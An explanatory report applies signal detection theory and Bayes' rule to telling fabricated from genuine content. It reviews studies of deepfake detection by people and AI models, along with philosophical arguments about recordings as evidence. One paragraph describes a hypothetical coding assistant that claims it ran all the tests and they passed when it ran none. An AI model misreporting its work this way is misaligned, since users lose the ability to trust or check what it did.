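# How suspicious to be when fabricated and genuine content look the same

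## The two errors and how they are measured

AI can now produce voices, pictures, videos and text that people often cannot tell from genuine ones. Criminals use it, for example, to imitate a relative's voice on the phone and urgently ask for money. In a 2023 alert, the US consumer-protection agency, the FTC, described a call in which someone who sounds exactly like the listener's grandson says in a panic that he has crashed the car, is in jail and needs money. The caller may be the grandson, or a scammer who copied a short clip of his voice from the internet and ran it through voice-cloning software. If the two calls would sound the same, the listener can learn little from the voice about how suspicious to be.

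Signal detection theory deals with decisions of this kind. Statisticians and psychologists developed its modern form in the early 1950s to study how people judge uncertain evidence, and doctors, engineers and memory researchers have used it since. Here, "fabricated" means made or altered by someone to pass for a record or statement it is not, and all other content is "genuine".

### Four outcomes

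A listener can be right about the call in two ways and wrong in two ways. The listener is trying to detect fabrication, so recognising a fabricated call is a "hit".

| | The listener treats the call as fabricated | The listener treats the call as genuine |
|---|---|---|
| **The call is fabricated** | Hit: the scammer gets nothing | Miss: the scammer gets the money |
| **The call is genuine** | False alarm: a relative in trouble gets no help | Correct acceptance: the relative gets help |

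Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, missed a fake. Arshad (2026) reports in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* that a man phoned her one morning in May and said a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He then played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. When her daughter did not appear at the agreed place, Del Mastro rang her and learned that she had been at work the whole time. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, lists such calls as "distress" scams and notes that scammers now also imitate close friends and other family members.

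False alarms leave fewer records. Suppose the grandson really is in jail, and his grandmother, who has heard about voice cloning, hangs up on him. He spends the night in a cell, but she has lost no money and has no crime to report, so her mistake will not appear in any fraud statistics.

### Why suspicion alone trades one error for the other

Signal detection theory assumes that a judge's evidence is noisy. Each call sounds wrong to the listener to some degree, perhaps because of an odd pause or a word the grandson never uses. If the listener can tell the calls apart at all, fabricated calls will sound more wrong on average. But a genuine caller on a bad line can sound more wrong than a good clone, so the two ranges overlap. The listener sets a cut-off for how wrong a call can sound, which the theory calls the criterion, and treats every call above it as fabricated.

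Suppose a listener, Ruth, receives 100 fabricated calls and 100 genuine ones over the years. She recognises 80 of the fabricated calls and wrongly rejects 30 of the genuine ones. If she had read about a scam beforehand and lowered her cut-off, so that a smaller oddity was enough to make her hang up, she would have caught about 91 of the fabricated calls. But she would have been no better at telling the two kinds of call apart, so she would also have rejected 50 of the genuine ones. The extra suspicion would have prevented about 11 misses and added 20 false alarms. Extra trust would have increased her misses and reduced her false alarms.

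Moving the cut-off can never improve both figures. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that a judge can raise the share of hits while lowering the share of false alarms only if the two ranges of evidence overlap less. Ruth would need better evidence, which she could get by asking the caller something only her grandson would know.

### Separating skill from suspicion

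Two rates describe how a judge performs. The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of fabricated items, and the false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of genuine items. From these two rates come two measures:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The first, pronounced "d-prime", is the judge's sensitivity, or how well the judge separates fabricated from genuine items. (Medical writers often use "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone.) The second, c, is the position of the criterion. The judge leans towards calling items fabricated when c is negative and genuine when it is positive.

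The function z converts a percentage to a position on the normal distribution, or bell curve. The position is the point with that percentage of the curve's area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and by symmetry z(16%) is about −1. Any spreadsheet can do the conversion.

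The formulas follow from a little algebra. On the scale of "sounds wrong", with the standard deviation as the unit, the average genuine call is at 0, the average fabricated call is at d′, and the cut-off is at k. The share of genuine calls above the cut-off then has a z-value of −k, and the share of fabricated calls above it has a z-value of d′ − k. Subtracting the first from the second removes k and leaves d′, the distance between the two averages. Taking the mean of the two and reversing the sign gives k − d′/2, which is c, the distance from the cut-off to the midpoint between the averages.

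Before any change in her cut-off, Ruth has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. The z-values are 0.842 and −0.524, so d′ = 0.842 + 0.524 ≈ 1.37 and c = −½ (0.842 − 0.524) ≈ −0.16. She has a moderate ability to tell the calls apart and a slight lean towards "fabricated". A d′ of 1.37 means that if Ruth heard one fabricated and one genuine call side by side, she would pick out the fabricated one about 83% of the time.

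Omar, a second invented listener, recognises only 50% of fabricated calls but also rejects only 8.6% of genuine ones. His z-values are 0 and −1.37, so his d′ is 1.37, the same as Ruth's, and his c is 0.68. He tells the two kinds of call apart as well as she does, but looks like a much poorer judge on fabricated calls alone because he needs more evidence before he hangs up. A third listener, Lena, is better than both of them at telling the calls apart.

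| Listener | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Correct if half the calls are fabricated | Correct if one call in ten is fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 75% | 71% |
| Ruth with the lower cut-off | 91% | 50% | 1.37 | −0.68 | 71% | 54% |
| Omar | 50% | 8.6% | 1.37 | 0.68 | 71% | 87% |
| Lena | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 90% | 90% |

The last two columns show why the percentage of correct answers can be a misleading measure of accuracy. Omar scores below Ruth when half the calls are fabricated and well above her when one in ten is, although neither has changed. In the second case, a listener with no ability to tell the calls apart could score 90%, the same as Lena, by believing every one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes a similar point with two imaginary people taking a face memory test. One answers 84% of the questions correctly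 and the other 74%, yet both have a d′ of 2.0, because the second says "I have seen this face" more readily. The same entry warns against testing people on only one kind of item. Someone who sees only fabricated pictures and calls them all fabricated gets a perfect score, whether or not they can tell fabricated pictures from genuine ones.

Radiologists encountered this problem before the theory existed. In 1949, as Stanislaw and Todorov relate, the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Researchers later found that part of the disagreement came from different criteria, with some radiologists needing less evidence than others to report disease. The profession responded by having radiologists review all the images with a low cut-off, then use a high cut-off to re-examine the images they had marked.

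Researchers now apply these measures to AI-generated content. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) use both formulas as given above and count a hit when an analyst labels an AI-generated image as AI-generated. Some researchers leave out the minus sign in c, which reverses its meaning, so readers comparing studies have to check which convention each one uses.

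d′ is independent of the cut-off only if both kinds of item produce bell-shaped distributions of evidence with the same standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal standard deviations especially doubtful, and researchers cannot test it with a single pair of rates. They have to ask people how sure they are, which gives a pair of rates for each level of confidence. A smaller problem is that rates of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite z-values, so researchers usually move them slightly towards 50% before calculating the measures.

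### From an alarm to a probability

d′ and c describe a judge's record over many calls. A grandmother with the phone in her hand wants to know how probable it is that this particular call is fabricated, and for that she also needs the base rate: the share of fabricated calls among all calls of this kind. Bayes' rule combines the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

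prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The prior odds are the odds that the call is fabricated before anyone examines it, and they come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the call is fabricated, divided by its probability if the call is genuine. The posterior odds are the odds after the listener has considered the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) notes that the likelihood ratio of a positive test result is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. For a listener who judges a call to be fabricated, those are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

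Suppose, for illustration, that one in five urgent calls for money in a relative's voice is fabricated, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. Ruth, using her original cut-off, judges one such call to be fabricated. Her likelihood ratio is 80/30, or about 2.7, so the posterior odds are about 2 to 3, which is a probability of 40%. Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 such calls, 20 are fabricated, and she flags 16 of them; 80 are genuine, and she flags 24 of those. So 16 of her 40 alarms are right, and a call she flags is still more likely to be genuine than fabricated. If she hears nothing wrong, the likelihood ratio is 20/70 and the probability of fabrication falls to about 7%.

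An alarm from Omar would be stronger evidence. His likelihood ratio is 50/8.6, or about 5.8, which would raise the probability to 59%. An alarm at Ruth's lower cut-off would raise it only to 31%. At a given sensitivity, each suspicion is weaker evidence when the listener suspects fabrication more readily. The listener can't decide what to do from these percentages alone, because the best threshold for action also depends on how harmful each error is.

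### What "look the same" means

In this report, fabricated and genuine content look the same when d′ is near zero for judgments based on appearance alone. They may still differ in details that the judge cannot use to tell them apart.

At a d′ of zero, the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, whatever the criterion. A listener who rejects 80% of calls will stop 80% of the scammers and turn away 80% of the relatives in trouble, and for a listener who rejects 10% of calls, both rates will be 10%. The likelihood ratio of either listener's alarm is 1, so by Bayes' rule the alarm leaves the odds of fabrication unchanged. If one call in five is fabricated, a call that either listener rejects still has a 20% chance of being fabricated.

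People find it hard to treat a convincing appearance as uninformative. Arshad reports that in 2024 a finance worker at a multinational firm in Hong Kong suspected a phishing attempt, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues he knew. They were all fakes, but he put his doubts aside and paid out about $25.6 million. If the fakes were as lifelike as real colleagues would have been, their appearance had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and gave him no reason to be less suspicious.

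The words "from appearance alone" matter because sensitivity depends on the evidence a judge uses as well as on the judge. A grandmother whose d′ is zero while she listens may do far better if she hangs up and dials a number she knows to be her grandson's, as the FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* advises. Calling back is a form of verification. It takes extra effort, here a few minutes, to learn whether the call is genuine without relying on how it sounds. The caller's request is another kind of evidence. The FTC lists demands for secrecy and for payment by wire transfer, cryptocurrency or gift card among the usual signs of a scam, and even a perfect clone of the voice does not hide them.

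The same reasoning applies to fabricated media, such as a cloned voice, a generated photograph or an altered video, and to false statements by an AI system about the world or its own work. For example, a coding assistant may report that it ran all the tests and that they passed, when it ran none. A true report could use exactly the same words, so a user who has only the text cannot tell the two apart better than chance. Accepting the false report is a miss and rejecting a true one is a false alarm, whether or not the system "meant" to deceive. The user can check the report by running the tests, which is the equivalent of calling the grandson back.

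## How well people can still tell fabricated content from genuine

Researchers typically test how well people can tell fabricated content from genuine by using AI-generated items as the fabricated content. They show people equal numbers of AI-generated and real items and ask which is which. Scores range from about 50%, no better than guessing, to nearly 90%, depending on the material and the people.

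### The pooled results up to 2024

Diel and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, *As good as chance*, combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images, 52% for text and 55.5% overall. The confidence interval for every figure includes 50%, the score people would get by guessing. The interval for audio is especially wide, from 38% to 83%, because it is based on only eight results.

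Diel and colleagues also estimated that participants had a 39% chance of detecting a fake, and called this worse than chance. The detection rate alone isn't enough to establish this, because performance also depends on how often people mistake genuine items for fakes. If participants wrongly rejected 28% of genuine items, for example, their d′ would be about 0.3, meaning that they did slightly better than guessing but tended to answer "genuine".

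Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of faces with 13,197 participants. They found almost the same average, 56.1%, but concluded that people perform above chance. The two analyses differ on whether the data rule out pure guessing, but both averages indicate a very weak ability. For a judge who favors neither answer, 56% correct is again a d′ of about 0.3. Participants did better on real faces than on fake ones, and results varied widely between studies.

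These averages are now mostly of historical interest. Diel and colleagues last searched for papers in October 2024, before the release of the video generators Veo 3 and Sora 2 and of ChatGPT-4o's built-in image generator. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) covers papers only up to December 2023. Much of the earlier work on faces used generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator, and some recent papers still do. For example, Proverbio and Dosaikina (2026) studied synthetic faces that viewers could not tell from real ones in *Neural signatures of hyper-realistic AI-generated faces*, but the faces came from a GAN, according to the description of their data, *Surpassing the uncanny valley*.

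### Images

In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) tested whether 165 volunteers could tell AI-generated images from real photographs. To make the test hard, Pavão ran captions of real photographs of men and women several times each through the image generator Midjourney v7 and kept only the most realistic results. The volunteers recognised 52% of the fakes and accepted 56% of the real photographs, so they were right 54% of the time. Accuracy varied widely between images, from 26% to 87%.

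Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, got a very different result with portraits. In July 2025 they had ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 each recreate 70 real photographs of faces. More than 1,600 people aged 20 to 69 then judged 20 portraits each and scored 85% on average. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* and found that people recognised 84.7% of the fakes and accepted 85.7% of the real photographs. Participants in their twenties scored much higher (88.5%) than those in their sixties (65.9%). All the participants came across the test online and chose to take it unpaid, so they may have been keener and more practised than the general public.

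How well people spot a fake picture also depends on its subject and on how it reached them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, tested 192 people, some with everyday pictures and others with news-type pictures of subjects such as wars, disasters and political events. The news-type fakes were made with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1. When shown the original files, participants recognised 65% of the everyday fakes and 46% of the news-type fakes. They accepted 82% of the real everyday pictures and 84% of the real news-type pictures as genuine.

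The researchers had also sent copies of the images through apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Instagram two to six times, which compressed them and removed detail. On these copies, participants recognised only 23% of the news-type fakes and called 21% of the real news pictures fake, so they could barely tell the two apart.

The same participants thought of themselves as suspicious. Of those who had seen the news-type pictures, 89% said they assume a picture is AI-generated when they cannot decide. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of a crisis of trust. But in the test, these people accepted most of the pictures as genuine, including most of the fakes. People's accounts of their own suspicion may be a poor guide to the criterion they use.

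In some experiments, people seem to do worse than chance. The University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear "hyperreal." These brain scans may explain why* (November 2026) describes a study in which 126 adults rated how real 80 faces looked. Both younger and older adults rated the 40 AI-generated faces as more real than the 40 photographs, and the effect was stronger in the older group. The suggested explanation is that generators produce something close to an average of many faces, which people find familiar and attractive.

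The result is hard to compare with the scores above because participants gave ratings instead of choosing between "real" and "fake", and the university does not name the generator. If the same pattern held for decisions, d′ would be negative. People would be noticing a real difference between the faces but interpreting it backwards, and a viewer who learned to distrust unusually average-looking faces could beat chance, at least until generators changed.

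### Video

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how well 973 US adults could tell real from AI-generated video in November 2025, using silent clips of everyday scenes. Half of the clips were real and half came from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time. Their average d′, a measure of how well they told the two kinds apart, was 0.66, and their c was 0.02, which means they had almost no bias toward answering "real" or "AI-generated".

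An average of this kind can combine easy and hard fakes. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 36 silent clips, including fakes made in three ways. Viewers spotted 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still picture, 49% of those in which it had extended real footage beyond the original frame, and 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description. They accepted 57% of the Veo 3 clips as real, compared with 64% of the real clips, so they could hardly tell the two apart. There were only six clips of each type, so one or two unusually good ones could have shifted the figures.

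People do better with altered footage of real people. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) had 100 people judge clips from DF40, a standard test collection that draws on YouTube videos, and another 100 judge clips that volunteers filmed at home. To make the fake home clips, the researchers used publicly available tools to swap the person's face. Participants judged 74% of the YouTube clips and 78% of the home clips correctly.

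All of these were recordings that people could watch without anyone pressing them for an answer. There is little evidence about live calls, such as the one that deceived the finance worker in Hong Kong. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested automated checks against live face swaps, but it used only six volunteers and two face-swap tools, and it had no human judges.

### Voices

Two studies used voice clones from the same company, ElevenLabs, and reached different conclusions. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people. Their 300 listeners correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real recordings, well above chance. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that listeners could barely tell clones from human voices. Their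 50 listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, which gives a d′ of 0.10, where 0 means no ability to tell them apart. A second experiment gave 0.13.

The recordings probably explain much of the difference. Lavan and colleagues used single sentences read aloud and removed breaths and background noise from both kinds of recording. Some of Barrington and colleagues' clips were longer and contained spontaneous speech, and listeners judged such clips more accurately. A scammer on a bad phone line may provide few of these clues. Lavan and colleagues collected their data in October 2024, so their clones are two years old.

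Sounding like a particular person is also a different task from sounding human. In a separate test, Barrington and colleagues played 304 listeners pairs of clips and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener said yes for 83% of the pairs with a real voice and its clone, but for 11% of the pairs with two different people with similar voices.

These listeners did not know the speakers. A grandmother knows her grandson's voice, but it is not clear that this would help her detect a clone of it. The review in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) includes an experiment in which participants correctly identified a clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases. Without the matching figure for the professor's real voice, we cannot calculate d′ from this result.

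The test closest to an actual scam is *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), in which 22 people heard the openings of scam calls, half in AI voices and half read by humans. They were right only 37.5% of the time. The paper reports a d′ near zero, which would mean listeners couldn't tell the voices apart, but accuracy that far below 50% would normally give a negative d′, which would mean they tended to mistake one kind for the other. With only 22 listeners and 16 clips, the study is weak evidence for either result.

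Lavan and colleagues also found that good fakes make people more likely to doubt genuine voices. Listeners called 81% of human recordings human when they were mixed with generic AI voices that did not imitate anyone in particular, but only 62% when the same recordings were mixed with voice clones.

### Text

Most readers cannot recognise AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to spot AI-written descriptions of a person and were right 50–52% of the time. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) analyses 2,318 judgments of news texts from six families of language models and finds that readers could not tell machine writing from human writing, whatever the size of the model.

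*Beyond Detection* (2026) describes an exception, a test of five people who regularly use language models for writing. Their majority vote was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or otherwise disguised. So the texts contained usable evidence that most readers miss. The newest model in that test, OpenAI's o1-pro, dates from late 2024, and the same people might do worse on current models.

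Who wrote a text and whether it is true are separate questions. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants recognised 58.6% of AI-written fake news as machine-written, but only 44.6% of truthful AI-written articles. They were better at judging truth, correctly identifying 75.1% of the fake news as false and 65.8% of the truthful articles as true. A reader who wants to know whether a story is true may therefore learn more from its claims than from signs that a machine wrote it.

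### Where d′ is near zero, and why results differ

The table puts the main results on one scale, d′. Xue et al. and Lavan et al. report d′ themselves. The other values come from applying the formula to average rates, so they are approximate.

| Material | Study | Fakes recognised | Genuine items accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News-type images after sharing through apps | Li and colleagues | 23% | 79% | 0.1 |
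| Voice clones, single clean sentences | Lavan and colleagues | 42% | 62% | 0.1 |
| Hand-picked Midjourney images of people | Pavão | 52% | 56% | 0.2 |
| Veo 3 clips from a written description | Sarfraz and colleagues | 43% | 64% | 0.2 |
| Everyday video from three generators | Xue and colleagues | 62.5% for both kinds together | | 0.7 |
| Voice clones, some longer and unscripted | Barrington and colleagues | 61% | 67% | 0.7 |
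| News-type images, original files | Li and colleagues | 46% | 84% | 0.9 |
| Clips animated from a still picture | Sarfraz and colleagues | 79% | 64% | 1.2 |
| Everyday images, original files | Li and colleagues | 65% | 82% | 1.3 |
| Portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | Kim and colleagues | 85% | 86% | 2.1 |

Selection explains some of the spread. Pavão threw away the unconvincing pictures, as anyone trying to deceive would. The generator also matters. In the portrait study, people recognised 89% of Imagen 3's faces but only 80% of ChatGPT-4o's. That study used only one type of picture and two generators, and participants first saw four practice portraits with the answers, so they had some chance to learn what to look for. Differences between people can be just as large, as the results for age and for regular users of language models show.

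Most of these experiments also probably make fakes easier to spot than they are in ordinary life, because participants know that some items are fake and are looking for them. Pavão's volunteers spent about seven seconds on each picture, and their fastest answers were close to guesswork. Someone scrolling through a feed may spend less time and never wonder whether a picture is fake. The even mix of real and fake items matters too, since people may lean toward one answer where fakes are much rarer.

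The premise that fabricated and genuine content look the same is close to true for short voice clones, the best generated images and video, forwarded news pictures, and most readers of AI-written text. It is false for younger adults looking at portraits from mid-2025 and for many viewers of face-swapped video. The top of the table is the safer guide for someone facing a possible deception, because deceivers can choose their best attempt and the target often receives a compressed copy.

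### Machines that see more and judge worse

AI systems can now beat people at some of these tasks. Kim and colleagues gave the portrait test to 19 vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Two models released in July 2026 clearly outscored people in their twenties, who achieved a d′ of 2.33. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3.13 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 3.41.

Fable 5 identified all 132 AI-generated portraits, but it also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI-generated. Its criterion (c) was −0.97, a strong bias towards answering "fabricated". With real and AI-generated images weighted equally, its accuracy was 88.6%, about the same as that of people in their twenties. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, it would have scored about 96%. GPT-5.6 Sol was biased towards answering "genuine", with a c of 0.44. It missed about 13% of the AI-generated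 portraits but called only 1–2% of the real photographs AI-generated.

The difference would matter a great deal where fakes are rare. Suppose a picture desk checks 1,000 portraits, of which 10 are AI-generated. At these rates, Fable 5 would flag all 10 fakes along with about 225 real photographs, so only 4% of its alarms would be right. Sol would flag about 9 fakes and 15 real photographs, and 37% of its alarms would be right, although its d′ is lower. (Sol's false-alarm rate is uncertain, since the test had only 66 real photographs.)

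Other models were even more biased toward one answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 called 68% of the real photographs AI-generated, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick judged nearly all of them real but identified only 9% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits as AI-generated. On average, people in every age group showed little bias toward either answer. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a photograph is real cannot see which way the chatbot is biased.

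A model's lean toward one answer can also change. Before the test, each model saw four example portraits with the correct answers. When the researchers repeated the test with different examples, about a quarter of the answers changed at least once over six runs, partly because of random variation. Fable 5 averaged 91.9% with five other sets of examples, so its 22.7% false-alarm rate is not a fixed property of the model.

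Software that detects fakes can fail on material unlike its training data. The 95 detectors that Postiglione and colleagues tested averaged 61% on the YouTube clips and 54% on the home videos, well below people's scores on both. Li and colleagues found that the detector SAFE recognised 98% of AI-generated images when given the original files, but fewer than 1% after the images had passed through messaging and social apps.

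People and detectors also tend to make opposite errors. Postiglione and colleagues pooled each group's judgments and examined the videos that one group got confidently wrong. People had accepted a fake in 22 of their 27 confident errors, while detectors had rejected a real video in all eight of theirs. No video produced a confident error in both groups, and averaging the two groups' judgments removed these errors altogether. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a detector can be useful as a second opinion even when it is less accurate than people.

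### Whether confidence tracks accuracy

People have some sense of when they are likely to be right. Participants in Postiglione and colleagues' study of home videos were 90% confident on average when they were right and 77% when they were wrong. Those in Li and colleagues' study grew justifiably less certain as sharing degraded the images. In Kim and Kim's study, participants who rated themselves after the test as better at spotting AI portraits tended to have scored higher, with a correlation of about 0.4 among phone users and 0.3 among computer users.

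Confidence beforehand is less informative. In the video study by Postiglione and colleagues, people's initial beliefs about their ability were unrelated to how well they did. Xue and colleagues' participants predicted on average that they would get 62% of the clips right, which was almost exactly the group's actual score. But individual predictions were often far off, and the difference between prediction and score had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Participants also overestimated their rank relative to others by about 13 percentile points.

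Participants in Postiglione and colleagues' study were underconfident when they called a video fake and overconfident when they called one real. A feeling of certainty that something is genuine therefore deserves less trust, especially for the kinds of material near the top of the table.

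## What a realistic recording still proves

If fakes can be as convincing as genuine recordings, then by Bayes' rule a convincing appearance is no longer evidence that a recording is genuine. This doesn't mean that recordings no longer prove anything, only that the viewer or listener falls back on whatever they had reason to believe before.

### A voice that sounds right

Suppose 1% of phone calls in a relative's voice are fabricated, and 98% of genuine calls sound right to the person who answers. The other 2% of genuine calls sound odd because of a bad line or a sore throat. Of 10,000 calls, 9,900 are genuine, and 9,702 of those sound right.

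With poor cloning software, perhaps 20% of fakes sound right. That makes 20 fabricated calls that sound right, alongside 9,702 genuine ones. A call that sounds right then has about a 0.2% chance of being fabricated, down from 1% before the listener heard the voice. If the software improves until 95% of fakes sound right, the chance is 0.97%, so she learns almost nothing from hearing a realistic voice.

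| Fakes that sound right | Chance that a call is fabricated if it sounds right | Chance that a call is fabricated if it sounds wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 29% |
| 95% | 0.97% | 2.5% |
| 98% | 1% | 1% |

The last column shows that an odd-sounding voice also becomes weaker evidence of a fake as fakes improve. It was a serious warning when most fakes were poor, but once fakes are good, nearly all odd-sounding calls come from real relatives on bad lines.

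If one call in 100 is fake, then even with perfect clones, 99 of every 100 calls that sound right are genuine. A voice that sounds right now reassures the listener less, but it gives her no new reason to think the call is fake. The lost reassurance matters more where fakes are common. If one in five urgent calls for money is fake, increasing the share of fakes that sound right from 20% to 95% raises the chance that a right-sounding call is fake from about 5% to nearly 20%. Better software may also attract more scammers and so make fake calls more common, but that is a separate change, and nobody can detect it by listening to one call.

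### Why a genuine video also tells viewers less

The philosopher Don Fallis makes a similar argument about video in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) explains that people trust video partly because, unlike a sketch or a spoken statement, it used to be slow and expensive to fake. Fallis asks what happens to that trust when faking becomes cheap.

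Fallis uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of information, on which a signal R carries the information that S is the case if R is more probable when S is true than when S is false. The higher the ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, the more information the signal carries. In Fallis's example, venomous coral snakes have brightly coloured bands, and some harmless snakes have evolved similar ones. Suppose that all the venomous snakes in a forest have bands, and so do 1% of the harmless ones. The ratio is 100, and bands are a strong warning. If mimics spread until half the harmless snakes have bands, the ratio falls to 2. A predator that sees a coral snake then learns much less from its bands, even though the coral snakes look the same as before.

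Convincing fakes weaken the evidence from genuine videos because viewers cannot tell them apart. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, points out that Fallis also argues that someone who forms a true belief by watching a genuine video may still not *know* it, because believing what videos show has become too unreliable a method.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) illustrate the argument with numbers in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*. Before deepfakes, a video of a politician committing a crime might have had a 90% chance of being true, and afterwards 50%. The odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1, so if nothing else has changed, the likelihood ratio is a ninth of what it was.

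The weakened video may still be strong evidence. Suppose the viewer thought the crime 1% likely before watching. Raising that to 90% takes a likelihood ratio of 891. Raising it to 50% still takes a ratio of 99 and makes the crime fifty times as probable as before. The video is worthless as evidence only if it was equally likely to appear whether the politician was guilty or innocent.

The chance that a recording is fake depends on whether somebody would make and circulate the fake, as well as on the quality of the software. Harris argues that whether fakes weaken evidence depends on how likely convincing fakes of the relevant kind are to exist. He rejects the view that fakes weaken evidence only when they actually exist, and the view that they do so as soon as people can make them. If the ability to make fakes were enough, photographs would have stopped being good evidence long ago. A video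 of a politician using a slur would also be as trustworthy as one of a politician uttering a platitude, although far more people would bother to fake the slur.

Harris also points out that the effect depends on the subject and the audience. Most deepfakes are pornographic, so they do little to weaken the evidence from a video of a politician's speech. A snake expert who can tell the two kinds of banded snake apart loses no information when mimics spread.

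Philosophers disagree about whether a low chance of meeting a fake is enough for knowledge. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* discusses lotteries as a problem for the view that it is. A person with one ticket in a huge lottery is almost certain to lose, but many philosophers would say the person doesn't know this before the draw. Someone deciding whether to send money can leave that dispute aside and work with the probability.

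### Recordings as a check on what people say

Most of what people know about public events comes from what others tell them. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) argues that recordings are an "epistemic backstop" that keeps this testimony honest, and is concerned about losing that backstop.

Recordings are useful partly because they expose false statements. President Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until in 1974 he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. In 2018 a Japanese finance official, Junichi Fukuda, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released an audio recording. Fukuda said he could not tell whether the voice was his, because he only heard his own voice through his body. The public did not believe him, and he soon resigned.

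Rini thinks a less visible effect matters more. People who know an event may have been recorded have a reason to describe it truthfully, whether or not a recording ever appears. She fears that a series of public disputes over possible deepfakes will remove that reason. Someone caught on tape could claim the tape is fake, and people who expect to be believed when they say this have less to fear from lying. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend". We could then trust a recording only as much as we trust the person who made it, as with a painting.

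Testimony has survived even though people have known for decades that photographs can be altered, but Rini argues that this is no guide to faked video, because video has been the check on photographs. When an odd picture of Joe Biden at a rally circulated in 2019, a journalist looked for video of the same moment. Machine learning also lets a forger answer challenges quickly. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter's arm, and said that no camera had captured it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles. Rini argues that the videos settled the matter partly because nobody believed anyone could fake them overnight.

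Rini's examples show that realism was only part of what made recordings persuasive. She imagines Nixon blaming voice-cloning software, but he would have struggled to do so even today, because the tape came from his own recording system and he handed it over himself. The recording of Fukuda came from his accuser, so the same excuse would work much better for him now. The danger Rini describes is therefore greatest for recordings by people whom the public has no other reason to trust. She notes that these include people whose word others have unfairly discounted, such as Black Americans who filmed police violence on their phones.

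Rini calls her predictions, made in 2020 about the next five or ten years, speculative. Her case rests on examples and includes no measurement of whether people lie less when they expect a recording, or more when they can dismiss one.

### Norms, sources and costs

*Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) argues that people who learn from recordings have always relied on other people, just as someone reading a thermometer relies on those who designed and maintained it. Habgood-Coote thinks Rini is therefore mistaken to treat watching a video as like seeing the event oneself, and to think that deepfakes make it more like hearing about the event from a stranger. Newspaper photographs are trustworthy because photojournalists treat manipulation as unprofessional and punish it. A deceptive deepfake breaks the rules of that practice and makes it less reliable, but the practice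 can survive some violations, as it has before.

Many photographs were faked before deepfakes existed. In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle published an article vouching for photographs of fairies that two girls had taken in Yorkshire. Kodak's technicians had found no sign of faking in them. Sixty years later the women admitted that they had posed with drawings on cardboard. Stalin employed teams of retouchers, who gradually removed all three of his companions from a 1926 group photograph. Habgood-Coote concludes from the history of manipulation that deepfakes are less novel than many writers suppose, and that societies should concentrate on the rules for making and sharing images.

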